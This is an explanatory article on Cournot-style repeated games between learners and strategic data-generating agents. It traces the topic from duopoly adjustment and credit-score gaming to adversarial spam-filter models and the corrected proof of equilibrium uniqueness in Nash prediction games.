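# Cournot-Style Repeated Games Between a Learner and Strategic Data-Generating Agents

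## What is a Cournot game between a learner and the people whose data it uses?

A Cournot game between a learner and the people whose data it uses is a model of two sides that repeatedly adjust to each other. The learner, such as a bank, uses data to fit a decision rule that turns measurements of a person into a score or a yes or no. The agents are the people or firms the learner judges with this rule, and they can change their own data by spending money or effort. The learner then refits the rule to the changed data, the agents adapt to the new rule, and the process repeats. In the simplest version, each side chooses its best response to the other's latest move without looking further ahead. The name comes from the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, whose 1838 *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* described two owners of mineral springs adjusting their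 output to each other in this way. Researchers use such models to study whether the process ever settles and whether the learner ends up with a useful rule.

### A credit score and its applicants

American credit scoring went through one round of this exchange in the 2000s. CU Times' *Fair Isaac moving to reign in credit renting practices* (2007) describes a trade in good credit histories. Someone with a score in the 500s would pay a cardholder with good credit to add them to an existing card as an "authorized user". The buyer never got the card or its number but, under the formula of the time, inherited the cardholder's good history. According to the Federal Reserve Board, a 2007 Fitch Ratings study pointed to authorized-user accounts on the records of high-scoring borrowers who later defaulted on their mortgages. Fair Isaac (later renamed FICO), the company behind the score, changed the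 formula. It said technology in its FICO 08 score would reduce the effect of "intentional tampering" while letting spouses and other genuine authorized users keep the benefit.

The authorized-user account is a feature, meaning a measured attribute that the rule uses as input. The fee to the cardholder is a manipulation cost, which is what the applicant pays to move a feature away from its natural value. Buying the history is a best response if no other action would leave the applicant better off under the current formula.

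Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) quantify such a response in *Performative Prediction* by simulating a bank with a public credit dataset. Applicants want a low predicted risk of default and can change some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. If the bank's rule puts weight θ on a feature, moving that feature from x to x′ costs (x′ − x)²/2ε, where a larger ε lowers the cost, and the best response is x′ = x − εθ. Suppose the weight on open credit lines is 0.5 and ε = 2. An applicant who closes one line lowers the risk score by 0.5 at a cost of 0.25, without changing their true chance of default. Closing a second line would bring both the total gain and the total cost to 1, so the applicant stops at one.

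The bank's best response is to retrain, which means choosing the rule with the smallest average error on the data that the previous rule produced. Both responses are myopic because each side reacts to the latest action it has observed without considering how the other will react.

### Two springs

Cournot's duopoly has the same structure but is much simpler. Two owners of identical springs sell water in one market, where the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose the price is 120 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs, and production costs nothing. The first owner earns q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂). For a given q₂, this profit is highest when 120 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, so the first owner's best response is q₁ = (120 − q₂)/2. By symmetry, the second owner's best response is q₂ = (120 − q₁)/2.

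If the owners take turns, the first produces 60 in response to a rival who produces nothing. The second then produces 30, the first cuts to 45, the second rises to 37.5, and the first cuts to 41.25. The distance from 40 halves with every move: 20, 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25. Cournot drew this as a staircase between two curves and described the reactions as "constantly declining in amplitude". The process in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the other's previous action is now called Cournot adjustment.

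At 40 each, the price is 40 and each owner earns 1,600. Neither can earn more by changing output alone, since moving to 39 or 41 brings in 1,599. A pair of actions with this property is a Nash equilibrium. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) defines it as a situation in which each player best-responds to what they believe the others will do, and those beliefs are correct. Before the owners reach 40, their beliefs are wrong. The owner who produces 60 assumes the rival will keep producing nothing, but the rival then produces 30. Each owner's expectation that the other will repeat its last output is correct only once both produce 40.

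Both producers could earn more than they do at equilibrium. If each held output at 30, the price would be 60 and each would earn 1,800. But the best response to 30 is 45, which earns 2,025, so each has an incentive to produce more and the arrangement breaks down. Cournot thought that only "a formal engagement" could sustain it.

An owner can also earn 1,800 without any agreement by committing to an output first. If the first owner commits to 60, the rival's best response is 30, the price is 30, and the leader earns 1,800 while the follower earns 900. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which one side commits first, anticipating the other's best response. Without the commitment, the leader could earn more by dropping to 45 once the rival has settled on 30. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*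 (2023) uses the same game with a price of 50 minus total output and a unit cost of 1. The leader then produces 24.5 and the follower 12.25, for profits of about 300 and 150. The paper's algorithm, playing the leader, reaches this equilibrium by gradually raising its output while the follower, which adjusts only to improve its own profit, cuts back.

Myopic adjustment requires less knowledge than commitment, which is much of its appeal. An owner can compute (120 − q₂)/2 from the demand curve and the rival's current output, without knowing the rival's costs or motives. To see that 60 is the right commitment, the owner must know how the rival will respond to every output the owner might choose.

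### Three springs

Cournot's adjustment process converges to equilibrium with two sellers, but the economist R. D. Theocharis showed in 1960 that it does not with three or more. Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz restate his model in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered* and point out that the Swedish economist Tord Palander had the argument in the 1930s. Demand is linear, unit costs are constant, and all firms move at once, each best-responding to the others' combined output in the last period. Every firm offsets half of any change in its rivals' output, so with n firms, a deviation of total output from equilibrium is multiplied by −(n − 1)/2 each period. With two firms the factor is −1/2 and the deviation dies out. With three it is −1, so the deviation changes sign each period but stays the same size. With four it is −3/2, and the deviation grows.

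With the demand curve above, three firms would be in equilibrium at 30 each. If they all start at zero, each produces 60 in the next period. Each then faces a combined rival output of 120 and produces nothing in the period after that, so they alternate between 0 and 60 forever. Four firms have their equilibrium at 24 each. If they start at 20 each, they go to 30, 15, 37.5, 3.75 and 54.4, and then also alternate between 0 and 60. Cánovas and colleagues prove that with five or more identical firms, every starting point leads to this cycle except those at which total output already equals its equilibrium value.

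The equilibrium still exists in all these markets, and the firms' incentives are unchanged, but the process that was supposed to lead to the equilibrium fails. In the cycle, each firm assumes that the others will repeat their last action, although they never do. *Rational expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis problem* (Puu, 2006) calls this assumption naive expectations.

But Theocharis's result depends heavily on timing. If the three firms take turns, as Cournot's owners did, their successive outputs are 60, 30, 15, 37.5, 33.75, 24.4 and so on, converging to 30. The lecture notes *Belief Based Learning* call both the simultaneous and the turn-by-turn versions Cournot adjustment, so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether to expect convergence. In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) give each firm only some probability of revising its output in a given period,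 partly to rule out such cycles.

A longer memory also helps. In fictitious play, a player best-responds to the whole record of the other side's past actions, as if each new action were a random draw from that record. In the duopoly only the average of the record matters, because profit is linear in the rival's output. The glossary entry *Cournot Learning* (2005) treats Cournot adjustment as the extreme case in which the player expects the rival to repeat its most recent action forever. If the three firms start again from zero but respond to averages, each produces 60 in the first period, as before. Each firm's average output is then 30, and since the best response to two rivals at 30 is also 30, all three firms stay at 30.

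Players may also follow rules that don't involve best responding. Ding and colleagues compare myopic best response with imitation, where each firm copies last period's most profitable output. When firms only imitate, their output tends toward that of firms that take the price as given, so they produce more and earn less than in the Nash equilibrium. Ding and colleagues report that laboratory subjects use a mixture of the two rules. A loan applicant who copies what worked for a neighbour is closer to an imitator than to a myopic best responder.

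### From outputs to rules and data

In the learning version, one "output" is the decision rule and the other is the data.

| In the duopoly | Between learner and agents |
|---|---|
| One owner's output | The decision rule |
| The rival's output | The agents' data |
| One owner's best response | Retraining on the latest data |
| The rival's best response | Gaming the latest rule |
| Nash equilibrium (40 and 40) | A stable rule and the data it brings about |
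| Stackelberg equilibrium (60 and 30) | The leader's optimum and the data that follow it |

A stable rule is already optimal on the data it brings about, so retraining returns the same rule. The rule and the agents' data form a Nash equilibrium because each is a best response to the other. The leader's optimum is the rule with the lowest loss once agents have responded to it. Perdomo and colleagues call the first rule "performatively stable" and the second "performatively optimal". They show that in strategic classification, the standard name for fitting rules to people who adapt to them, the performatively optimal rule is the Stackelberg equilibrium. How much the learner gains by committing to that rule is less clear-cut than in the earlier comparison of 1,800 with 1,600.

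Other papers make the correspondence exact in related settings. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. It defines a game between a forecaster and a second player who tries to match the outcomes the forecast causes, and proves that a forecast is stable exactly when it is part of a Nash equilibrium of that game. Conversely, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) converts a two-player game into a strategic classification problem whose stable points are the game's approximate Nash equilibria. A general method for finding stable rules would therefore also solve such games, which suggests that no easy method exists.

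Papers in this literature rarely mention Cournot. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer study a learner and an adversary who each choose once, at the same time, and they mention Cournot games to exclude them from their scope. *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), describes a Stackelberg competition in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier before a "Contestant" responds. Perdomo and colleagues come closest to Cournot's process of alternating best responses. They call retraining "repeated risk minimization" and treat it as "a natural equilibrating dynamic rather than a nuisance".

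The duopoly also suggests when that dynamic should converge. In retraining, the bank and the applicants usually take turns. The bank deploys a rule, applicants respond, and the bank refits. So the number of applicants does not by itself cause the instability Theocharis found, since applicants in the basic model react to the rule and not to one another. Convergence depends on the combined strength of the applicants' response to the rule and the bank's response to the data. In the duopoly, each owner offsets half of the other's change, so a disturbance shrinks to a quarter of its size after both have responded. If a small change in the rule moves the data a lot, and the refit then moves the rule a lot, the disturbance can grow.

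Cournot considered that possibility for his springs. It would occur if the two curves crossed the other way round, but he ruled this out because the nature of demand makes the output that drives the price to zero larger than the output a monopolist would choose. A learner has no comparable guarantee. In the credit simulation, retraining settles within a few rounds when manipulation is hard and diverges when it is easy enough.

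The distinction between short and long memory also applies here. A bank that refits its model on last quarter's applicants is playing Cournot adjustment, but if it pools every application it has ever received, its behavior is much closer to fictitious play.

### What each side has to believe

Cournot adjustment assumes that each side sees the other's last move. The learner can meet this condition fairly easily. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the learner does not know the agents' true features or manipulation costs. It sees only the features they submit and, after classifying them, the correct labels. It can refit a rule with this information, but it cannot directly work out which rule would be best once everyone has responded. Agents may see less. The buyers of rented credit histories did not need the formula as long as they knew that authorized-user accounts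 counted, but they were then responding to one part of the rule and guessing at the rest.

Each side also expects the other's move to persist. This was doubtful even in the credit case, since the trade press was reporting Fair Isaac's planned change in June 2007, and anyone thinking of renting a credit history could read about it. A player who notices that the other side reacts in a regular way can do better by predicting its next move than by assuming it will repeat its last one. *Learning to Play Best Response in Duopoly Games* (Wenzelburger, 2003) pairs a naive firm, which expects its rival to repeat its last output, with a firm that estimates the naive firm's response function from past market data and uses it to forecast the naive firm's next output.

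Finally, each side ignores its own influence on what the other does next. A single loan applicant among many thousands has almost none, because one person's data barely shifts the refitted rule. The bank clearly does have influence, since its rule is the reason the applicants changed their data. In the duopoly, too, an owner can gain by using its influence. If it kept producing 60, without announcing anything, a Cournot rival would cut back to 30 at the next move, and the owner would earn 1,800 in every period after that. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) points out that an opponent can do the same to a player who best-responds to the average of past play, by knowing the player's payoffs and holding to the Stackelberg action. This takes longer because the average still includes the old outputs.

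## How did the first models of adaptive spammers and fraudsters work?

Computer scientists began studying this exchange because of spam. Spam filters of the early 2000s learned from messages that people had sorted into spam and genuine mail, and they worked as long as new messages resembled those. Learning theory usually makes the same assumption, that the training data and the test data (the data a rule is applied to once it is in use) follow one probability distribution. Spammers deliberately broke that assumption by changing their messages. As Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), standard filters did well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and to break up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. When designers changed the filters to detect those tricks, spammers found new ones.

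Card fraud has the same structure. In *Prediction Games*, Brückner (2012) describes thieves who adjust how much they charge, and at what kinds of business, to avoid setting off the card company's alerts. He also includes drug resistance, where a model predicts which treatment will work, doctors prescribe it, and the virus mutates in response.

Data can also change for reasons unrelated to the filter. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, give the example of the word "hurricane", which may mark spam in one season's mail and be useless in the next. A learner can follow that kind of drift by refitting now and then. But if "free" disappears from spam because the filter penalises it, refitting will lead spammers to change their messages again. Dalvi and colleagues point out that the methods then available for drifting data allowed for change over time but not for change in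 response to the classifier.

### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues set up a game between a learner and an adversary, a single player who represents all the spammers. The learner starts with an ordinary filter, the adversary finds its best response to that filter, and the learner then finds its best response to the adversary.

The filter is naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Each word adds to a message's score the natural logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in genuine mail, so a word ten times as common in spam adds 2.3. The filter blocks a message when its score passes a threshold, which depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In the experiments, a correct decision gains 1 point, a missed spam loses 1, and blocking a genuine message loses 10, 100 or 1,000. If blocking a genuine message loses 10 points, the filter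 should block a message only when it is more than (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not, which is a score of about 1.7. If it loses 1,000 points, the odds must exceed 500 to 1.

Suppose a spam message scores 6.0, which is 4.3 too high to get through the filter. Adding "linguistics" would lower the score by 2, "workshop" by 1.5 and "syntax" by 1. Together they lower it by 4.5, so the message passes. If each added word costs the spammer 1 and a delivered message is worth 20, the spammer gains 17 by adding all three. If the words needed would cost more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

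When all words are equally hard to add, the spammer adds the most innocent-looking ones first. When some are harder to add than others, the task becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack a bag with the most value for the least weight. Finding an exact solution can take impractically long, so Dalvi and colleagues round the scores to whole numbers and build up the disguise that takes the least effort, one feature at a time.

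### The filter's reply

The learner knows the spammer's costs and payoffs, so it can compute how the spammer would disguise any given message. Because these disguises don't change genuine mail or the overall share of spam, the learner only has to revise the probability that a spammer would send a particular text.

For each incoming message, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. It also counts the message itself if the spammer would have had no reason, or no worthwhile way, to change it. A message that contains "linguistics", "workshop" and "syntax" and only just clears the threshold therefore looks more suspicious than before, because a likely piece of spam differs from it by three words.

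A filter can use the same reasoning to let through some genuine mail. If a spammer could easily have disguised a message that the ordinary filter would block, the message probably did not come from a spammer, because a spammer would have disguised it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on the Ling-Spam collection, which holds 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. They tried three kinds of disguise, in which the spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. The table gives the mistakes when blocking a genuine message carries a penalty of 10.

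| Spammer's disguise | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter | Genuine mail blocked, ordinary / aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – | 2 / – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 2 / 0 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 | 2 / 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 / 1 |

Adding words to spam defeated the ordinary filter completely, but the aware filter undid almost all of the damage. With the payoffs above, the ordinary filter's average utility fell from about 0.93 per message to 0.66, and the aware filter raised it to 0.94. The drop looks small only because most of the mail is genuine. On a second collection, where spam made up more than half of the 1,431 messages, the ordinary filter's utility fell below zero.

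These results show what a learner can gain if it has the right model of its opponent. The simulated spammer used the procedure that the filter assumed, and the filter knew the spammer's costs exactly. The spammer also knew every detail of the original filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that last assumption unrealistic and instead studied attackers who have to reverse engineer the filter. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that real players would have only a rough guess of each other's parameters.

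### What happens after the first exchange

The full calculation covers one move by the spammer and one reply by the learner. After that, the filter is no longer naive Bayes, so the method for finding the spammer's best disguise does not apply directly.

Dalvi and colleagues got round this by simplifying the spammer's task. In each further round, the spammer fits a naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and finds the disguise that takes the least effort to fool that model. The learner responds with its adversary-aware rule. The spammer then fits a new naive Bayes model to that round's messages and the filter's verdicts on them, and targets that model next. They checked that the naive Bayes model performed about as well as the real filter, and ran the game for about 14 rounds in which the spammer disguised messages by adding words.

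The two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's utility alternated between two values because spammers kept adding and dropping the same words. For example, spammers add "syntax" to every message because it looks innocent. The next model is trained on a great deal of spam containing the word and stops treating it as innocent, so spammers drop it. Once the word has disappeared from spam, it looks innocent again, and spammers go back to using it.

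This is close to the cycle of Theocharis's three firms. Dalvi and colleagues compare their procedure with evolutionary game theory and do not mention Cournot, but their spammer is as myopic as those firms. The set-up probably exaggerates the cycle, because each new model is trained only on the latest round and loses information about the words spammers used in the round before. A model trained on all the earlier rounds would keep that information. Even with the cycle, the adversary-aware filter clearly beat the ordinary one in every round.

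Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists when every possible change to a message either reduces the spammer's payoff by one unit or is impossible, but there are generally too many possible filters to search for it. Even a filter that checks for only five words can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 messages, and there are 2³², or more than four billion, ways to sort those into spam and genuine mail. They also doubted that an equilibrium would be much use against spammers who do not play optimally. They left open the best disguise against an adversary-aware filter, the best filter against that disguise, and the conditions under which such a sequence converges.

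### Adversaries who only want to do harm

Other researchers fixed a set of changes that an adversary could make to the data and assumed it would choose the one that hurt the learner most, so they did not need to model what spammers want. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. The learner's best choice is the minimax rule, which has the smallest worst-case loss.

The models differ mainly in the changes they allow. The minimax probability machine, which Lanckriet and colleagues introduced in 2002, assumes knowledge of only the mean and covariance of each class (where its data are centred and how they spread). Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer explain in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012) that it minimises the highest error rate that any data with those properties could produce. It expands an ellipsoid around each class until the two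 touch, and draws the boundary where they meet. *Convex Learning with Invariances*, by Teo, Globerson and colleagues, deals with changes to an input that should not affect its label. Brückner and colleagues count its method among those that prepare for the worst such transformation.

Globerson and Roweis let the adversary delete up to K features from each message. Suppose two filters block any message scoring above zero, and a spam message contains "free", "offer" and "click". The first filter gives "free" a weight of 4 and the other words 1 each, while the second gives each word a weight of 2. Both filters then subtract 2, so both give the message a score of 4. If the adversary deletes "free", the first filter's score drops to 0 and the message gets through, while the second filter's score drops to 2 and the message is still blocked. Training against the worst deletion therefore spreads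 the weight over several words. Globerson and Roweis show that one can find the best weights efficiently, because the most damaging deletion always removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer.

They compared their robust filter with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores the adversary. They trained both on 50 messages and deleted up to 50 features from the test messages. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, the robust filter made fewer mistakes even when no features were deleted. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, it did better up to about 20 deletions, after which both filters were no better than always guessing the more common class.

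That is stronger evidence of robustness to missing data than to spammers. In the companion experiments with handwritten digits, which the spam tests followed, the deletions were random. The experimenters also chose K using held-out examples with the same number of deletions, so the learner was tuned on the kind of deletions it would face. When the task was to tell 4s from 7s with 50 pixels missing, preparing for more deletions helped only up to K = 25. Random deletions do less harm than the worst possible ones, so a learner that prepares for the worst 50 is too cautious.

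Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, give each feature a value and let the adversary remove any set of features whose total value stays within a limit. Their method also caps the weight of any one feature. One of their examples is a door lock's fingerprint reader smudged with oil. They accept that in many natural settings no adversary chooses the damage, but they assume the worst case because they want the classification rule to be as robust as possible.

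### Why a spammer is not the worst case

A spammer is trying to sell something, which limits the changes worth making. An oily smudge has no such goal, so it makes sense to prepare for anything it might cover.

Suppose there are 1,000 genuine messages and 1,000 spam messages, and every spam message contains "cheap", "pills" and a link to an online pharmacy. One filter blocks every message with such a link, which catches all the spam and one genuine message. Another blocks every message with at least two of the three features, which catches all the spam but also 30 genuine messages about cheap pills. As in the experiments above, the penalty is 1 for a missed spam message and 10 for a blocked genuine message.

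The adversary can now delete one feature from each spam message. Deleting the link does the most damage to the first filter, because all 1,000 messages then get through and the learner's loss is 1,000 + 10 = 1,010. No single deletion gets more spam past the second filter, so its loss stays at 300. The minimax learner therefore chooses the second filter.

But a message without the link earns the spammer nothing, because its readers can't reach the shop. A spammer who wants sales therefore has no reason to make the one change that defeats the first filter, so the learner's real loss with that filter would be 10. By guarding against that change, the learner has blocked 29 more genuine messages and moved weight away from the link, the feature the spammer most needs.

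*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) gives two real-world examples of this point. A spammer could evade detection by sending a genuine call for papers from an academic journal, but would sell nothing. Malicious software that sends spam from a hijacked computer could escape notice by cutting its output to almost zero, but would then earn almost nothing. Brückner and colleagues similarly call the worst-case assumption "overly pessimistic" in cases such as fraud, because a thief who profits from stolen account details is not aiming for the exact opposite of what an email provider wants.

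The deletion models are pessimistic in another way. Globerson and Roweis apply the worst deletion to every training example, including genuine messages, which a spammer cannot edit. Dalvi and colleagues let the adversary change only spam.

The advantage of the worst-case approach is that its guarantee holds whatever the adversary wants, provided the adversary keeps to the allowed changes. A learner that relies on the spammer's profit motive can go wrong if it misjudges the profits. In the example, the first filter would fail badly if spammers found that readers would type in the shop's address themselves. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017) still knew of very few earlier studies that weighed an attacker's wish to evade the classifier against the need to keep the attack effective.

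### Who moves first?

When both sides have their own aims, the order of moves matters, as it did for the two spring owners. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues make the adversary the leader. It chooses how to transform its data, and the learner then fits the best rule to the transformed data. Each side knows the other's payoffs, so the adversary can predict how the learner will respond to each transformation. The researchers argue that the learner still has an advantage because it chooses which features to measure before the game begins.

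In the simplest simulation by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, a single feature averages 5 for good objects and 1 for bad ones. Without manipulation, the best rule misclassifies about 0.2% of objects. The adversary can multiply the feature of its bad objects by any number in a given range. It then gains 1 − a × (distance moved) from each undetected object, or nothing if that is negative, where a is the penalty per unit of distance. When a is zero, the adversary moves its objects in among the good ones, and even the best rule misses many of the bad objects. Moving an object from 1 to 4 gains the adversary 0.4 if a is 0.2, and nothing once a reaches a third. As a rose from 0 to 0.7, the adversary moved its objects less and less, and both its gain and the error rate fell to near zero.

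A learner can use this to decide which features to rely on, since one that separates the classes well today may be worthless if it is easy to fake. A lender could, for instance, check whether applicants really own their homes, which makes ownership harder to fake. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, a shorter account of the same model, gives the example of spam in 2005, when providers reduced its share of email by checking senders' network addresses and blocking a port that hijacked home computers used to send mail. Both measures were harder for spammers to get round than a filter based on words.

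The model has only one round. The shorter paper states without proof that once the two sides reach the equilibrium, neither will change its action in later rounds. This theorem starts from the equilibrium, so it does not show that repeated responses would lead there. It also seems to hold only if the adversary looks ahead. A myopic spammer facing a fixed filter may find a more profitable disguise than the equilibrium one, just as the leading spring owner is tempted to change output once the rival has settled. Only the expectation that the learner will refit the filter would keep the spammer from switching.

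In Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model, the learner commits to a rule first and the data generator responds. In another model, by Brückner and colleagues, both sides move at once, and each knows the other's objective but not its choice. They treat all email senders, honest and dishonest, as one player, and suggest that a learner who keeps updating on new data is in effect playing this game repeatedly. Of the models compared here, only Dalvi and colleagues' follows the players through successive rounds.

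| Model | Order of moves | Information | Aims | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Ordinary filter, then spammer, then learner | Both know all costs and payoffs; spammer assumes the filter is unaware of it | Separate; spammer pays for changes | One exchange solved, about 14 rounds simulated |
| Lanckriet and colleagues | Learner, then worst case | Learner knows each class's mean and covariance | Directly opposed | One |
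| Globerson and Roweis | Learner, then adversary | Adversary knows the rule; learner assumes a limit on deletions | Directly opposed | One |
| Dekel and Shamir | Learner, then adversary | Adversary knows the rule; learner assumes a limit on total damage | Directly opposed | One |
| Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues | Adversary, then learner | Each knows the other's payoffs; learner sees the changed data | Separate; changes reduce adversary's profit | One |
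| Brückner and Scheffer (2011) | Learner, then data generator | Data generator sees the rule | Separate | One |
| Brückner and colleagues | Both at once | Each knows the other's costs but not its move | Separate; data generator pays for changes | One |

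## When does the simultaneous game have one equilibrium, and did it help filter spam?

Spammers often write a campaign before seeing the filter, which email providers fit without having seen the campaign. Brückner and Scheffer modeled this as a game in 2009, and Brückner and colleagues corrected and extended it in 2012. Both sides choose at the same time, each knows the other's objective, and the learner uses its strategy from a Nash equilibrium.

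Brückner thinks simultaneous moves describe the filtering of outgoing mail well. A spammer who ignores the provider's filter will probably lose the account, so the spammer has little chance to test the filter and adjust. If a provider lets spam out, other providers may block its server, so it also has to guess right the first time.

### What each side pays

The learner chooses a list of weights w, one for each feature. A message with features x gets the score w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight, and a positive score means spam. The data generator, which stands for all senders together, replaces each message xᵢ in the learner's training sample of n messages with an altered version x′ᵢ. These hypothetical messages show what the old mail would have looked like if senders had already changed their habits. Both sides calculate with them because neither has the future mail.

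Let yᵢ be 1 for spam and −1 for genuine mail. In the version called Nash logistic regression, the costs are:

- Learner: Σ cᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·x′ᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²
- Data generator: Σ dᵢ ln(1 + e^(w·x′ᵢ)) + (μ/2n) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The learner's first term is close to zero for messages well on the correct side of the boundary and grows as they move to the wrong side. The data generator's first term grows with the score whatever the label, because honest and dishonest senders both lose when the filter blocks their mail. The factors cᵢ and dᵢ, which each sum to 1 over all messages, allow a message to matter more to one player than to the other.

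The second terms are regularizers, which penalise extreme choices. The learner's regularizer keeps the weights small, a standard way to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training data. The data generator's regularizer penalises changes to messages, and the penalty quadruples when a message moves twice as far. For a spammer, it represents how much disguising a message weakens the sales pitch. The numbers λ and μ set how strongly each side is penalised.

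Senders care whether a message gets through, but a yes-or-no outcome has no slope to calculate with, so the model uses smooth curves. As a result, the spammer's loss keeps rising with the score well beyond the point where the filter is certain to block the message. A second version, the Nash support vector machine, uses a curve that is exactly zero for messages safely on the correct side of the filter's boundary.

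### One message, three equilibria

Suppose the mail consists of one spam message with one feature, the amount of sales talk, which measures 8. The learner's penalty for using weight is very small (λ = 0.001), and the spammer's penalty for changing the message is fairly large (μ = 1). This game has three equilibria.

| Filter's weight | Sales talk after disguise | Score | Learner's cost | Spammer's cost |
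|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 6.73 | 8.6 | 0.001 | 9.4 |
| 7.5 | 0.57 | 4.3 | 0.04 | 31.9 |
| 13.1 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 32.7 |

If the learner puts a small weight on sales talk, heavy disguise isn't worthwhile for the spammer, so most of the sales talk stays in and the small weight is enough to catch it. If the learner uses a large weight, the spammer removes nearly all the sales talk, and the learner then needs the large weight to detect what is left. In both cases, each side's choice is a best response to the other's, although both sides would prefer the first equilibrium.

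When the game has several equilibria, the two sides may prepare for different ones. If the learner chooses 1.27 while the spammer prepares for a weight of 13.1, the learner's cost is 0.67, which is higher than at any of the three equilibria. If the learner chooses 13.1 while the spammer expects 1.27, the message scores 88 and the spammer's cost is 89. Brückner and colleagues point out that such mismatches can make both players' costs arbitrarily high. Brückner and Scheffer warned that playing an equilibrium could then leave the learner worse off than preparing for the worst case. The players can't talk to each other, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium gives them no way to choose among several. Brückner and colleagues therefore treat the equilibrium filter as a rational choice only when the game has exactly one equilibrium.

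### When is there exactly one?

At least one equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. Each player's cost must be continuous and, as a function of that player's own action, strictly convex (shaped like a bowl). Each player's set of possible actions must be compact (bounded and including its edges) and convex (without gaps or dents). A bowl-shaped cost has a single lowest point, so each player has exactly one best response to any action by the other, and this response changes without jumps as the other's action changes.

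Brückner explains the rest by having each player pick a number between 0 and 1, so that every pair of choices is a point in a square. One player's best responses form an unbroken curve from the left side to the right, and the other's from bottom to top. The curves have to cross, and any crossing is an equilibrium.

These conditions do not fit email perfectly. A message either contains a word or does not, so its features are zeros and ones, but the model also allows fractions in between. Brückner and colleagues expect this to make the filter more defensive than it needs to be, though less defensive than a worst-case filter.

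They add three conditions to rule out a second crossing. First, the two loss curves must have the same curvature at every score. The logistic curves meet this condition because ln(1 + e^s) and ln(1 + e^(−s)) differ by s, which is linear and so has no curvature. The researchers call this restriction crucial because the equilibrium may not be unique without it.

The penalties must also be large enough in combination. With the regularizers above, the condition is

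λμ > τ² n Σ cᵢdᵢ

where τ is the largest possible size of half the sum of the two loss curves' slopes. If all messages count equally, n Σ cᵢdᵢ is 1. For logistic curves τ is always below 1, so it is enough that λμ is at least 1. The cheaper it is for senders to change their mail, the more strongly the learner has to hold down its weights. This agrees with ordinary statistical advice, which is to fit old data less closely when it is a poor guide to new data.

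Finally, the price of altering one message must not depend on how senders alter the others, unless each message matters equally to both sides.

In the example, λμ is only 0.001. If λ rises to 1, one equilibrium remains, in which the filter's weight is 0.38 and the spammer reduces the sales talk from 8 to 7.6.

The condition on λμ is so strict because of genuine mail. With spam, the learner's loss falls as the score rises while the spammer's loss grows, so the slopes partly cancel and half their sum stays below ½. With genuine mail, both losses rise with the score, so the slopes add up and half their sum can approach 1. Shared interests can produce several equilibria, just as two friends who want to meet can have several good places to do it.

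### The mistake in the first proof

In a stronger theorem from 2009, Brückner and Scheffer claimed that the equilibrium was unique whenever one side's loss rose with the score and the other's fell, provided that the losses were smooth and convex and the regularizers strictly convex. They set no minimum for λμ. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found a flaw in the proof and became a co-author of the 2012 paper that repaired it.

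The proof uses a matrix M that records how the slope of each player's cost changes when either player moves. The game has only one equilibrium if M is positive definite, meaning that vᵀMv is positive for every list of numbers v that aren't all zero. Brückner and Scheffer split M into parts and argued from the signs of the parts' eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. That argument works for symmetric matrices, but M is generally not symmetric, because the learner's effect on the slope of the spammer's cost need not equal the spammer's effect on the slope of the learner's cost.

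The sum of two matrices with only positive eigenvalues can have a negative eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2) and eigenvalues 6 and −2. Even the first matrix alone is not positive definite, since its quadratic form at v = (1, −1) is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2.

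Both the theorem and its proof were wrong. The spam message with three equilibria meets all of the theorem's conditions: the learner's loss falls with the score, the spammer's loss rises with it, both losses are smooth and convex, and both regularizers are strictly convex.

The 2012 proof also splits the matrix, but it first rescales the rows for each message by cᵢ/dᵢ. Equal curvature then makes one part symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues. The minimum for λμ makes another part positive definite, and adding the remaining part leaves the sum positive definite.

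The 2009 algorithm relied on the faulty theorem, so the spam filters tested that year had no valid guarantee that their equilibrium was unique. The flaw does not affect their measured error rates.

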